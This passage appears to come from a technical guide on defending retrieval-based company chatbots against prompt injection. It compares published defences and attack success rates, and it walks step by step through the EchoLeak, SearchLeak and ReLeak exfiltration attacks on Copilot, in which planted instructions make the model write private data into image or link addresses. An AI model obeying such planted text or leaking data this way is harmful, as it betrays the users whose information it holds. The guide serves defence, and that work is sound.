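The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the operator's instructions telling the model not to follow orders found in documents. Hines, Lopez and colleagues tested this at Microsoft in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). They generated 1,000 documents, each containing a variation on one simple attack that told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. An attack succeeded only if it took over the whole reply. A normal summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack, so the reported rates are lower than they would be if every visible effect counted. The attacks, which were fixed in advance, succeeded about 60% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and adding the instruction hardly changed that.

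Delimiters are symbols placed before and after a document, with a note telling the model what they mean. They cut the success rate of injection attacks by about half. But an attacker who learns the symbols can put them in his own document, so Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters.

When the prompt included examples of attacks and correct replies, the attack success rate fell below 5%. Hines and colleagues had little confidence in this result because their examples inevitably resembled the attacks in their test.

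A reminder's position also seems to matter. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) compared eight defences for Gemini 2.0 against planted text designed to make the model copy a user's passport number into a calendar entry that the attacker could read. A warning placed after the retrieved text worked much better than an explanation with examples placed before it. The warning was against revealing private information, which wouldn't suit a chatbot that has to give out account numbers. The company can instead use that position for a reminder that only the employee's question and the operator's rules count as instructions.

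### Marking every part of a document

Delimiters mark only where a document begins and ends. Spotlighting, a family of methods from Hines and colleagues, includes two that mark all the text in between.

Datamarking puts a symbol between the words, so a line of the expense policy becomes "file^claims^within^30^days", and the operator explains the symbol in its instructions to the model. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was summarizing documents, this lowered the attack success rate from at least 50% to about 3%. On questions about a document, which is closer to the company's use, 8% of attacks still succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% against GPT-4. Datamarking didn't hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests.

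Encoding converts the whole document into another notation, such as base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols, and the model decodes it while reading. With encoding, no attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo was summarizing and 1.8% succeeded when it was answering questions, but the model became much worse at its ordinary work. GPT-4 still performed well on most tasks. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for highly capable models, and only after testing it on the intended task. The company has another reason to avoid encoding, because if the model decoded one digit of a bank account number wrongly, the wrong digit would look like any other.

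The builder should assume that attackers know the operator's instructions, including the marking method. The software can therefore choose a new random marker for every question and insert it at random points in the text. With *N* possible characters and a marker *m* characters long, an attacker who guesses once has this chance of being right:

$$\frac{1}{N^{m}}$$

If the marker is five characters long and drawn at random from a set of 30 characters, an attacker has a one in 24.3 million chance of guessing it. The software also has to remove the markers from any text the model quotes. Code samples from the engineering wiki need separate treatment, since datamarking may not work well on code.

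These results come from a simple attack on models that are now old, and results against stronger attacks are less encouraging. Shi and colleagues tested a form of spotlighting on Gemini 2.0, using planted texts that a program had refined against the undefended model. Spotlighting helped only marginally, even though nobody had adapted the texts to it. It still adds little enough overhead to be worth using as one layer of defense. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines it with hardened operator instructions and Prompt Shields, its attack detector.

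### Training models to rank instructions by source

Model developers can also train a model to give instructions from some sources more weight than others. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy", in which the operator's instructions take precedence over the user's, and text returned by tools such as search comes last. In the training examples, a document contains an instruction, and the correct answer is the one the model would have given without that instruction. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, point out that this training requires access to the model. A company that rents a model can only choose one that its developer has already trained this way.

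StruQ, by Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), combines training with reserved separators. The software places the task and the data in separate parts of the prompt and deletes any separators it finds in the data. The developer trains the model to ignore instructions in the data part, using examples that contain them. Without this training, a model may follow those instructions despite the separators.

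SecAlign (2024), from several of the same researchers, trains the model on pairs of answers. For a poisoned input *x*, the answer *y*₊ does the operator's task and *y*₋ obeys the planted instruction. Training reduces this quantity:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y_{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y_{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

Here π₀ is the probability the original model gives to an answer, and π is the probability under the model in training. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the training responds to differences from the original model. The quantity falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely. StruQ's training examples contain only good answers, whereas SecAlign's also contain bad answers to avoid. The SecAlign paper reported attack success rates below 10% for a range of attacks,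 some much stronger than those used in training.

Google used similar training for Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues generated thousands of successful attacks on invented conversations and trained the model on answers that ignored the attacks. They counted an attack as successful only if the model sent the private data to the attacker through a working call to the email or calendar tool.

| Attacks | Gemini 2.0: success (%) | Gemini 2.5: success (%) |
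|---|---|---|
| Older texts, written against Gemini 2.0 | 92 | 18 |
| Strongest adaptive attack, email | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Strongest adaptive attack, calendar | 100 | 94.6 |

The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why the strongest attack still worked almost as well on the calendar. Other attacks succeeded much less often against the new model, and one that had worked 98.6% of the time on the calendar failed every time. The training didn't noticeably reduce the model's general abilities. All these figures are for the model alone, without the extra protections in Google's products.

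If Google had tested Gemini 2.5 against only the older attacks, it would have concluded that the model was far safer than it was. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences, so a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a chatbot can resist an attacker who knows how it works.

### Classifiers that screen passages

A classifier checks text for attacks before it reaches the chatbot's model. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden phrases, which David C warns against because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Trained classifiers generalise better, but they tend to flag harmless text that gives instructions, which is a serious problem for an engineering wiki.

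Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, tested several detectors on 659 invented pairs of questions and retrieved texts:

| Detector | Attacks caught (%) | Honest texts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| List of text patterns | 68.8 | 12.9 |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier | 88.8 | 7.0 |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0 | 69.0 |
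| Rai's small language model | 99.4 | 2.6 |

Rai's model has about 0.5 billion parameters and takes the question and the retrieved text together as input. A sentence such as "Delete all previous output" belongs in a disk utility's manual but not in a news report, so Rai tested the model on 120 pairs, each with the same sentence in a benign context and a malicious one. The model classified both versions correctly in 75% of the pairs. ProtectAI's classifier did so in 54%, and Prompt-Guard in only 9% because it also flagged most of the benign versions.

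The comparison favours Rai's detector because one large language model wrote both the detector's training examples and the test, while the rival products had trained on other data. A second model checked the labels, and Rai dropped the test items on which the two disagreed, which were probably the hardest. The 99.4% is the share of attacks that the detector flagged. Rai didn't measure whether a chatbot would have obeyed the attacks, or test the detector against adaptive attackers.

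The detector also flagged only 2 of 300 false passages from *PoisonedRAG*, fewer than the same model had flagged before Rai trained it. Rai acknowledges this as a limit of the design, since those passages contain no instructions.

The detector took a median of 293 to 404 milliseconds to process a single request, depending on the software that ran it. Employees might tolerate that delay, but the company could avoid it by screening each passage once, before it enters the index.

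### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose the index holds 100,000 passages, 10 of them malicious, and the company buys a detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of honest text. Both rates are invented, and the false alarm rate is lower than any in Rai's test. The scan flags

$$10\times 0.99\approx 10 \quad\text{malicious passages and}\quad 99{,}990\times 0.01\approx 1{,}000 \quad\text{honest ones.}$$

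Only about 1% of the flagged passages are malicious. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each flagged passage would need about 50 hours to check them all, and might well overlook a malicious one after reading several hundred harmless ones.

Real detectors would probably produce more false alarms. A scan of the index has no employee question to pair with each passage. When Rai hid the question from his detector, it flagged 3.8% of harmless texts instead of 2.6%. At that rate, it would flag about 3,800 passages in this index. Prompt-Guard would flag 69,000. Company documents differ from Rai's invented ones, so the builder should first run any detector on a few hundred ordinary wiki pages and count the false alarms.

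Ten malicious passages may also be an overestimate. Rai cites Khodayari and colleagues (2026), who searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed planted instructions on 11,700 pages, about one in 100,000. An internal index may hold none until somebody targets the company. Every alarm before then would be false, and people would get used to ignoring them.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also had a 1% false alarm rate and its errors were independent, both detectors would flag only about 10 of the 1,000 harmless passages. In practice, both are likely to wrongly flag the same passages, such as a page telling engineers to delete a log file.

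After the first scan, the detector only has to check changed pages. At the earlier figure of 400 changed pages a day, with five passages per page, it would check 2,000 passages and raise about 20 false alarms, which would take someone about an hour to read. People already read all changes from low-trust sources in full, so the detector is most useful for wiki edits that nobody reviews.

Screening at question time avoids the pile of pages to review, but it can remove honest passages from answers. With five passages per question and independent errors, the share of questions that lose at least one is

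$$1-0.99^{5}\approx 4.9\%$$

Losing a passage does little harm when several pages cover the subject. But if the lost passage is the only one that states the expense limit, an employee who asks about the limit gets no answer.

### What to do with a flagged passage

The company can quarantine a flagged passage, lower its rank in the search results, or leave it in place and have someone review it.

Quarantine keeps the passage out of every search until a person clears it. It is the safest response for supplier PDFs and text emailed from outside. For the handbook, however, it would let an attacker with an editor's stolen password hide the expense policy by adding one suspicious sentence. The software should therefore quarantine only the new version and keep using the last approved one.

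Down-ranking a page is a poor response to a suspected attack, because the model may still read the page. In the first similarity example, the old wiki page scored 0.99. Multiplying that score by 0.8 would give 0.79 and drop the page from first place to third, but the model would still read it because it receives three passages per question. A planted instruction may work just as well from third place. Down-ranking does keep honest pages available, and it is reasonable for a page that may be out of date, where a better page can take its place.

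High-trust pages that trigger only weak alarms can stay searchable while someone reviews them. The reviewer can start with the passages that employees' questions retrieve most often, since a page that no search returns can't mislead anyone yet. It helps to show the reviewer who last changed the text, what triggered the detector, and the previous version. The company's security training may contain examples of prompt injection, so someone should add it to a list of known false alarms.

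### How much several layers achieve together

Ahmed and colleagues combined three layers of defence, which screen the user's question, label and scan the retrieved passages, and check the finished answer. The labels show the model where each part of the context came from. The final check is for signs of a successful attack, such as text copied from the operator's instructions. The researchers tested a customer-support chatbot with 500 documents, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They counted an attack as successful if the model abandoned its assigned behaviour, leaked its instructions or produced unsafe content.

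| Defence | Attacks succeeded (%) | Honest questions blocked or altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 0 |
| Screening questions | 44.2 | 5.1 |
| Labelling and scanning passages | 51.8 | 1.3 |
| Checking answers | 38.6 | 6.7 |
| All three | 11.3 | 4.8 |

The layers added a median of 61 milliseconds to each answer. The large drop in successful attacks suggests that the layers catch different attacks, but the 11.3% success rate is only weak evidence of how well they stop attacks planted in documents. Users typed 184 of the 284 test attacks into the chat, and the other 100 came through documents, which the first layer doesn't check. Of the 32 attacks that got through all three layers, eight used suggestions in documents that were too mild for the scan to recognise. The attackers were not familiar with the defence.

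The full system's reported false alarm rate of 4.8% is hard to believe, because question screening alone blocked or altered 5.1% of honest questions and the two added checks can't undo that. Ahmed and colleagues explain that labelling leaves fewer attacks for the last layer to catch, but honest questions contain no attacks, so this doesn't account for the lower rate. The paper also gives the total number of attacks as 2,240 in one place and 2,840 in another. A builder should expect the full system to block or alter somewhat more than 5% of honest questions.

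Another problem is that the labels rank retrieved text above the user's question, whereas OpenAI's hierarchy ranks it below. OpenAI's order is much safer for the company's chatbot, because a supplier's PDF should never override what an employee asked.

### Attack rates for current models

Newer models are much more resistant to prompt injection than those in most of these experiments, but published attack success rates vary with the task, the attacker and the number of attempts. Developers report many of these rates in "system cards", the documents that accompany a new model. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card for a Claude model from July, and VentureBeat has reported on the cards for two earlier Claude models. The security firm Gray Swan publishes its own comparison, which iAfrica covered in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety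 Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0 |
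| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3 |

The figures for Opus 4.6 and for coding with Opus 4.8 exclude Anthropic's additional safeguards. With those safeguards, the 78.6% falls to 57.1% and the 7.0% falls to 2.1%.

The 15-attempt figures measure results against a persistent attacker, who may not know the defence, so they shouldn't be read as results against an adaptive attacker. The Gemini and Opus 5 figures also shouldn't be ranked against each other, because they come from different publications and the tests may differ.

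Opus 4.6's results with the graphical interface show why the number of attempts matters. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost always succeed. The reported rate was 78.6%, which suggests that every attempt failed on some tasks, while a few attempts were enough on others. A fraudster at a supplier who keeps rewording his PDF is trying to find one of the more vulnerable tasks.

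OpenAI reports robustness scores instead. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, the kind that arrives in documents. The gap to a perfect score is nearly 300 times larger for indirect attacks. These scores can be compared with a 15-attempt rate only if they also count 15 attempts.

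iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable in Gray Swan's comparison. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Nemotron, and run it on their own machines. A company might do this to keep its documents in-house, but it would then need stronger protection around the model.

Most of these tests involve systems that can take actions, such as coding assistants. The company's chatbot is read-only, and a fraudster can succeed just by getting it to give a wrong account number. The test results may not apply to it, so before release the company has to measure how often its own chatbot obeys instructions in retrieved documents.

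### Why the risk remains, and why training still helps

Because models don't separate instructions from data, David C doubts that any of these methods will fully prevent prompt injection. He suggests treating the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special rights that someone with fewer rights tricks into misusing them. Developers can usually fix such a program, but a language model stays confusable, so the organisation has to reduce the chance and the consequences of an attack and accept the remaining risk. If it can't accept that risk, he writes, the task may not suit a language model.

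Recent results are the best reason not to be too pessimistic. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. OpenAI has trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses that its developers can then fix. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests are no longer useful for comparing good models.

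This is consistent with the view of David C., who expects such methods to make attacks harder and objects only to products that claim to stop them. A parameterised query protects a database no matter how often an attacker tries or how much he knows, whereas training lowers the attack success rate, which a persistent attacker can raise again. The true rate may also be above zero even if no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Attacks can also be cheap. Shi and colleagues needed less than $10 to produce a text that was highly successful against an undefended Gemini 2.0, though a newer model would probably cost more to attack.

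The lower rate is still worth having. If 1,000 planted instructions reached the model and each got one attempt, about five would succeed against Opus 4.8 and two against Opus 5, at the benchmark rates of 0.5% and 0.2%. The company should pick a resistant model, mark the retrieved text and repeat the reminder after it, since these measures take little work. It should also keep bank details out of the supplier index's answers altogether, and it still needs limits on the chatbot's links and tools because some instructions will get through.

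David C also recommends logging enough to spot an attacker who is still refining the wording of an injection. If the detector flags four PDFs from one supplier in a week, someone should phone the supplier, using a number already on file, and ask whether it sent the PDFs.

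## Closing the routes by which an answer can leak data or trigger actions

The chatbot's images, links, saved files and tools need limits of their own, because the model will obey some planted instructions.

### How an answer carries data out

Most of the data thefts that researchers have demonstrated follow the lethal trifecta. Text from an outsider makes the model gather private information that the user is allowed to see, and a feature of the chatbot sends it to the outsider.

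That feature is often an image, because the browser sends the image's full address to a server, whose operator can read it in the log. Suppose an HR manager discusses salaries with the company's chatbot and then asks about a supplier. The supplier's PDF contains an instruction for the model to add an image whose address ends with one of the salaries. The manager's browser requests the image, and the salary appears in the fraudster's log, even if no image exists at that address. An address of 2,000 characters (an illustrative limit) has room for about 300 words, or most of a typical passage.

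Permission checks don't prevent this, because the manager is allowed to read the salaries. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside an organisation makes the model use internal data without the user's consent. Willison wrote in June 2025 that flaws of this kind had already appeared in a dozen products.

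### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches an employee's mail, files and Teams chats. Ravia's team, then part of the security firm Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data by sending one email, which the employee didn't even have to open. The flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. The attack met a safeguard at several points, and a stronger control could have stopped it at most of them:

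1. The outsider's email landed in the mailbox that Copilot searches. It read like instructions to a human recipient, and Microsoft's injection classifier let it through. Leaving outside mail out of the index would have ended the attack here.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a work question, and the search returned part of the email along with internal documents. The researchers had written a long email on many HR topics, so it came up for a range of questions. The software could have dropped outside passages from any context that also contained internal ones.
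3. The model picked the most sensitive details in its context, which included the retrieved files and the earlier conversation, and wrote them into a web address. Software that records where each piece of data came from could have refused to let an outsider's text decide where internal data goes.
4. Copilot normally deleted outside links and images from its answers, but the filter missed some of the valid ways to write them. Displaying the answer as plain text would have left no link or image to miss.
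5. The employee's browser tried to load the image. Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a browser may load a page's material, and the attacker's server wasn't on it. A Microsoft Teams service was on it, however, and that service fetched the attacker's address on the browser's behalf. Microsoft could have taken the service off the list or limited which servers it could contact.
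6. The answer didn't cite the email, because the email had asked not to be mentioned. If the software had listed every document it gave to the model, the employee could have seen that an outside email was involved, though too late to stop the theft.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published its advisory on 11 June and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Customers could hardly have checked this, since a victim would have seen at most a broken image, but Microsoft runs the Teams service and could presumably search its logs.

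Reddy and Gujral argue that a hard separation between trusted and untrusted text could have blocked EchoLeak. They advise never placing outside mail in the same context as internal documents, which would have worked. They also suggest a less strict measure, putting tags around outside text and instructing the model not to obey anything between them. This is too optimistic, because such tags are only delimiters, which Hines and colleagues found to be a weak defense.

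As far as Ravia's team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack at the time. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* describes settings Microsoft offered afterwards that keep outside mail or mail with sensitivity labels away from Copilot, though they make Copilot somewhat less useful. A company shouldn't rely on the labels alone, because a fault let Copilot read labelled emails in early 2026.

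### SearchLeak and ReLeak

In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on the version of Copilot that searches company data. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that the instruction arrived in a link to Microsoft's own search page, which ran it as a question as soon as the employee clicked. Copilot then searched the employee's mailbox and put an email's subject line, which might contain a login code, into an image address. The attack didn't need a planted document, so keeping outside mail out of the index wouldn't have prevented it.

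Microsoft's software converted any markup in the answer into harmless text, but only after the model had finished writing. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, a permitted site, and Bing's image search server then sent its own request to the attacker's address.

Taler recommends sanitizing output when the chatbot displays it and treating any permitted site that fetches URLs on request as a possible route for leaking data. When a link supplies a question, the company's chatbot should also put it in the text box and wait for the employee to send it. Some employees would send the question without reading it, but others would notice that they hadn't written it.

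Microsoft assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and fixed it on its own servers. Microsoft has no evidence of malicious use, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The company rated the flaw critical, although it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, partly because the victim has to click a link. Needing a click offers little protection where people open links to Microsoft pages all day.

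ReLeak needed no click. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published these three attacks on 3 December for Cato AI Labs, the new name of Aim's research team. Each begins with an outsider's email, but the data leaves by a different route. The table follows the account in Infosecurity Magazine:

| Route | How the data left | Number | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Bing fetched an image whose address contained the data | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
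| Saved file | Copilot saved a document with a link containing the data, and Microsoft's background software opened the link | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Code sandbox | Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to an outside server | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

The file attack worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Microsoft's software could follow the link even after the employee had ended the chat. A builder should therefore treat a saved file as a possible network connection. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, was supposed to block outgoing traffic.

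Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the fixes took between 4 and 16 weeks. It knew of no affected customers. When the news appeared, only the sandbox flaw had a full public record, with a severity score of 8.6. Details of the other two came from Cato.

Cato's researchers concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in saying this, but two attacks through Bing support the criticism. SearchLeak used Bing to carry data out in June, and Cato reported the second attack after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. It is unclear from the published accounts whether both used the same Bing function. Removing Bing from the list of permitted sites would have blocked both.

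### Restricting what an answer may contain

The invented company runs its own chatbot, so it can apply controls that a Copilot customer would have to request from Microsoft. The simplest is to display every answer as plain text from the first word, so that the browser never treats the model's output as code. If employees want bold type or numbered lists, the software can recognise just those elements and create the formatting itself. This is safer than accepting everything the model writes and deleting the dangerous parts, as Copilot's filter did when it missed some links.

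Many messaging programs turn web addresses into links, even in plain text, and some fetch a preview before anyone clicks. If the company delivers answers through such a program, it should turn off previews and delete any web address the model writes.

Some wiki pages make little sense without their diagrams. The indexing program can copy the diagrams to the company's own storage, and the model can then include one in an answer by giving its number. The browser loads the stored copy and never contacts an outside server.

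Links can work the same way. The model cites "passage 3", and the software checks that it retrieved passage 3 for this question, then takes the page's address from the index. The model never writes the address, so it can't put confidential data, such as a salary, there. Checking only that a link leads to an approved site is less secure, because EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks all sent their requests to approved Microsoft sites. But employees lose links to outside pages, such as the tax authority's guidance, unless someone approves the full addresses in advance.

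The content security policy is still a useful second barrier, but it controls only the browser. The company's servers need their own firewall rules that block all outgoing connections except those to named services, such as the model provider and the login system. The same rules should cover any program that converts files or creates previews. They should also restrict DNS lookups, because a domain name sent to an outside server can itself contain data. A sandbox that adds up expense claims needs no network connection.

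To test the rules, the company can have the chatbot put a harmless address on a company test server into an answer, a saved file and a piece of code. Someone should check the server's log for requests to that address straight away and again the next day, because background software may open a link hours later. Saved files, like answers on the screen, should contain no live links, remote images or spreadsheet formulas that fetch data.

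The company should also keep outside text and private documents in separate conversations. It already keeps supplier PDFs in a separate index, but that isn't enough if the HR manager can switch to "supplier documents" in the middle of a chat about salaries. Switching should start a new session with an empty context. The same should apply to outside emails if the company ever indexes them. The drawback is that an employee who wants to compare a supplier's new prices with the internal budget would have to ask about each in a separate session and compare the figures herself.

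Separate sessions wouldn't stop a contractor, or someone with a stolen employee password, from planting an instruction in the wiki, so the limits on images, links and outgoing connections have to apply to internal sessions too.

### Approving the exact action

If the company later lets the chatbot send emails and update supplier records, a person should approve each action first, because a planted instruction could trigger it.

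A request to approve a change to a supplier's bank details should name the supplier, show the old and new account numbers in full, and link to the document that the new number came from. Without these details, the employee can't judge a request such as "Update the supplier's details?" A request to approve an email should show every recipient's full address and the complete text, including attachments. The software must build this display from the command it is about to run, because if the model writes the description, a planted instruction can make it describe a fraudulent change as a routine correction. Once the employee approves, the software should run that command unchanged, and ask for approval again if anything in it differs.

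An employee who gets too many approval requests will probably approve them unread. The company can avoid this by letting searches run without approval and requiring it only before the chatbot changes a record or contacts someone. A change to a supplier's bank details also needs a check outside the chatbot, such as a phone call to the supplier.

### Fixing the plan before reading the documents

A chatbot with tools may also search, read the results, and then choose whether to search again, use a tool or stop. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) calls this "agentic" RAG. Each result goes into the model's working memory and influences the next choice, so an instruction in the first document retrieved can determine every later action.

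Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the assumption that models will keep obeying some planted instructions. They propose that once a model has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to build such a system:

- In the *action-selector* pattern, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. The company's chatbot could choose between opening a helpdesk ticket and displaying the holiday calendar.
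- With *plan-then-execute*, the model lists all its steps before it reads any document. A document can then change the contents of an email, but it can't add another email to the plan.
- *Map-reduce* has a separate model read each document and return a tightly limited result, such as yes or no, which the software then combines. A planted instruction in one supplier's PDF can't affect how the system reads another's.
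- The *dual LLM* pattern uses one model with tools that never sees untrusted text, and another that reads the text but has no tools. The first handles the second's results as sealed variables, without seeing what they contain.
- In *code-then-execute*, the model writes a short program for the whole task, and the software runs it.
- *Context minimisation* removes text that later steps don't need. After turning an employee's question into a database search, for example, the software can delete the question, so an instruction typed into it can't influence the answer.

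All six patterns give up some flexibility. For example, an engineer might ask the chatbot to restart the build server by following the steps on its wiki page. The chatbot can't settle on a plan before reading the page, because the page contains the plan. The company could write an approved restart program in advance and let the chatbot select it, or leave the task to the engineer. The paper is a design guide that applies its patterns to ten example applications, such as an email assistant and a customer service chatbot, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed against them.

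### Tracking where data may go

A fixed plan doesn't solve everything, as Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose an employee asks the chatbot to send the expense policy to a new contractor whose email address is in an onboarding note. A model that has seen only this request could write the following plan, simplified here:

```
note    = find("onboarding note")
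address = extract(note, "contractor's email address")
policy  = find("expense policy")
send(to=address, text=policy)
```

An instruction in the note can't add a fifth line to the four approved ones. But an attacker who can edit the note can replace the contractor's address with his own, and the approved lines will then send him the policy.

Their system, CaMeL, addresses this by keeping a record for each value in the program. The first model writes the program. A second model, which has no tools, does the extraction on the second line. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, records the sources of every value and who may read it. When the program combines several values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on into a new value *v*, the interpreter combines their sources *S* and permitted readers *R*:

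$$S(v)=\bigcup_i S(v_i),\qquad R(v)=\bigcap_i R(v_i)$$

The new value thus has all the sources of its parts, and its readers are limited in the same way as those of a summary of several restricted documents. Before an email leaves, the interpreter can check that the recipient *a* is allowed to read the text *t*:

$$a\in R(t)$$

If only staff may read the expense policy, the attacker's outside address fails this check, and the interpreter stops or asks the employee. The genuine contractor's address would also fail if she doesn't have a company account yet. The employee would then have to decide whether to allow the address, so even this design sometimes depends on a person reading carefully.

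Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, so each task would cost much more for a company that pays per token.

Seven percentage points is a modest loss for a chatbot that can send emails or change supplier records. An attacker won't get past the interpreter by rewording the note 200 times. The loss could be larger or smaller for questions about a company's documentation, which the AgentDojo tasks didn't include.

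The guarantee covers only what the security rules forbid. Someone has to write and update those rules for every tool. A rule that lets any employee receive HR files would allow a leak to any employee. Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge that side channels can reveal data indirectly. If a program contacts an outside server once for each unpaid invoice, the server's owner can count the invoices without seeing any of them.

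A read-only chatbot needs little of this, because its software can search once, produce one answer and stop. The company would be wise to start with a read-only chatbot and add a tool only when employees need it often enough to justify writing the rules.

### A safe action based on a false answer

An employee asks the chatbot that has tools to add the deadline for an expense claim to her calendar. It finds "90 days" on the old wiki page and prepares the entry. It follows the plan it made before reading anything, and no private data leaves the company. The approval request shows the exact date, but the employee doesn't know the rule, so she accepts it and Finance later rejects her claim.

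The CaMeL paper excludes such cases from its guarantee, noting that an attacker could still make an assistant summarise an email incorrectly, as long as this changes no action and leaks no data.

Recording the sources of each value helps when the software itself acts on the value. A tool that updates supplier records can refuse any account number that didn't come from the finance records, so it would reject the number from the forged page. This check doesn't cover payments that employees make themselves, and the tool will still accept a wrong number if somebody in finance recorded it.

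## Measuring how far retrieval reduces wrong answers

Nobody had tampered with the page behind the 90-day deadline in the employee's calendar. A company will still get wrong answers like this one even if no attacker ever targets it. Before paying for a better model or better search, it needs to know how many wrong answers it gets and what causes them.

### Six causes of a wrong answer

An honest error can start in the document collection, in the search or in the model. The expense question can go wrong in all three places:

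| Cause | What happens | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer isn't in the collection | A contractor asks about her own deadline. No document covers contractors, and the model tells her 30 days | Someone writes the rule down |
| The search misses it | An employee asks about "getting money back for a train ticket". The policy speaks of "reimbursement", and the search returns only tickets about trains | A better search, or more passages per question |
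| The page is outdated | The search returns only the old wiki page, and the model correctly reports that it says 90 days | An expiry date on the page |
| Passages conflict | The model receives both pages and answers "30 to 90 days" | A rule about which source comes first |
| The model misreads a passage | The policy counts 30 days from the end of a trip, and the model counts them from the purchase | A better model, or a check of the answer |
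| The model adds a claim from its training | The model says 30 days, then adds that a manager can extend the deadline, as many firms allow | A check of each claim against the passages |

The same wrong answer can have different causes. If the chatbot answers "90 days", it may have received only the old page, received both the old page and the current policy but used the old page, or misread a line in the policy saying that the 90-day limit has ended. Investigators need to see the passages the model received to tell these causes apart. A page planted by a fraudster can mislead the chatbot in the same way as an outdated one.

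Retrieval mainly helps with questions that a model couldn't answer from its training. It can't help if nobody wrote the answer down, and it makes two of these errors possible: repeating an outdated page and mixing up two conflicting ones.

### A test of three legal research tools

In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, began selling chatbots that answer lawyers' questions from the companies' own databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Neither company published evidence for its claims about hallucinations.

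Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three of these products and to GPT-4, which had no database to search. Eighty questions were general legal research, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they couldn't pick the ones the products got wrong. They scored every answer by hand. A fourth scorer, who hadn't seen the first scores, rescored 48 answers and agreed 85% of the time.

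An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The last column below is calculated from the others and excludes incomplete answers.

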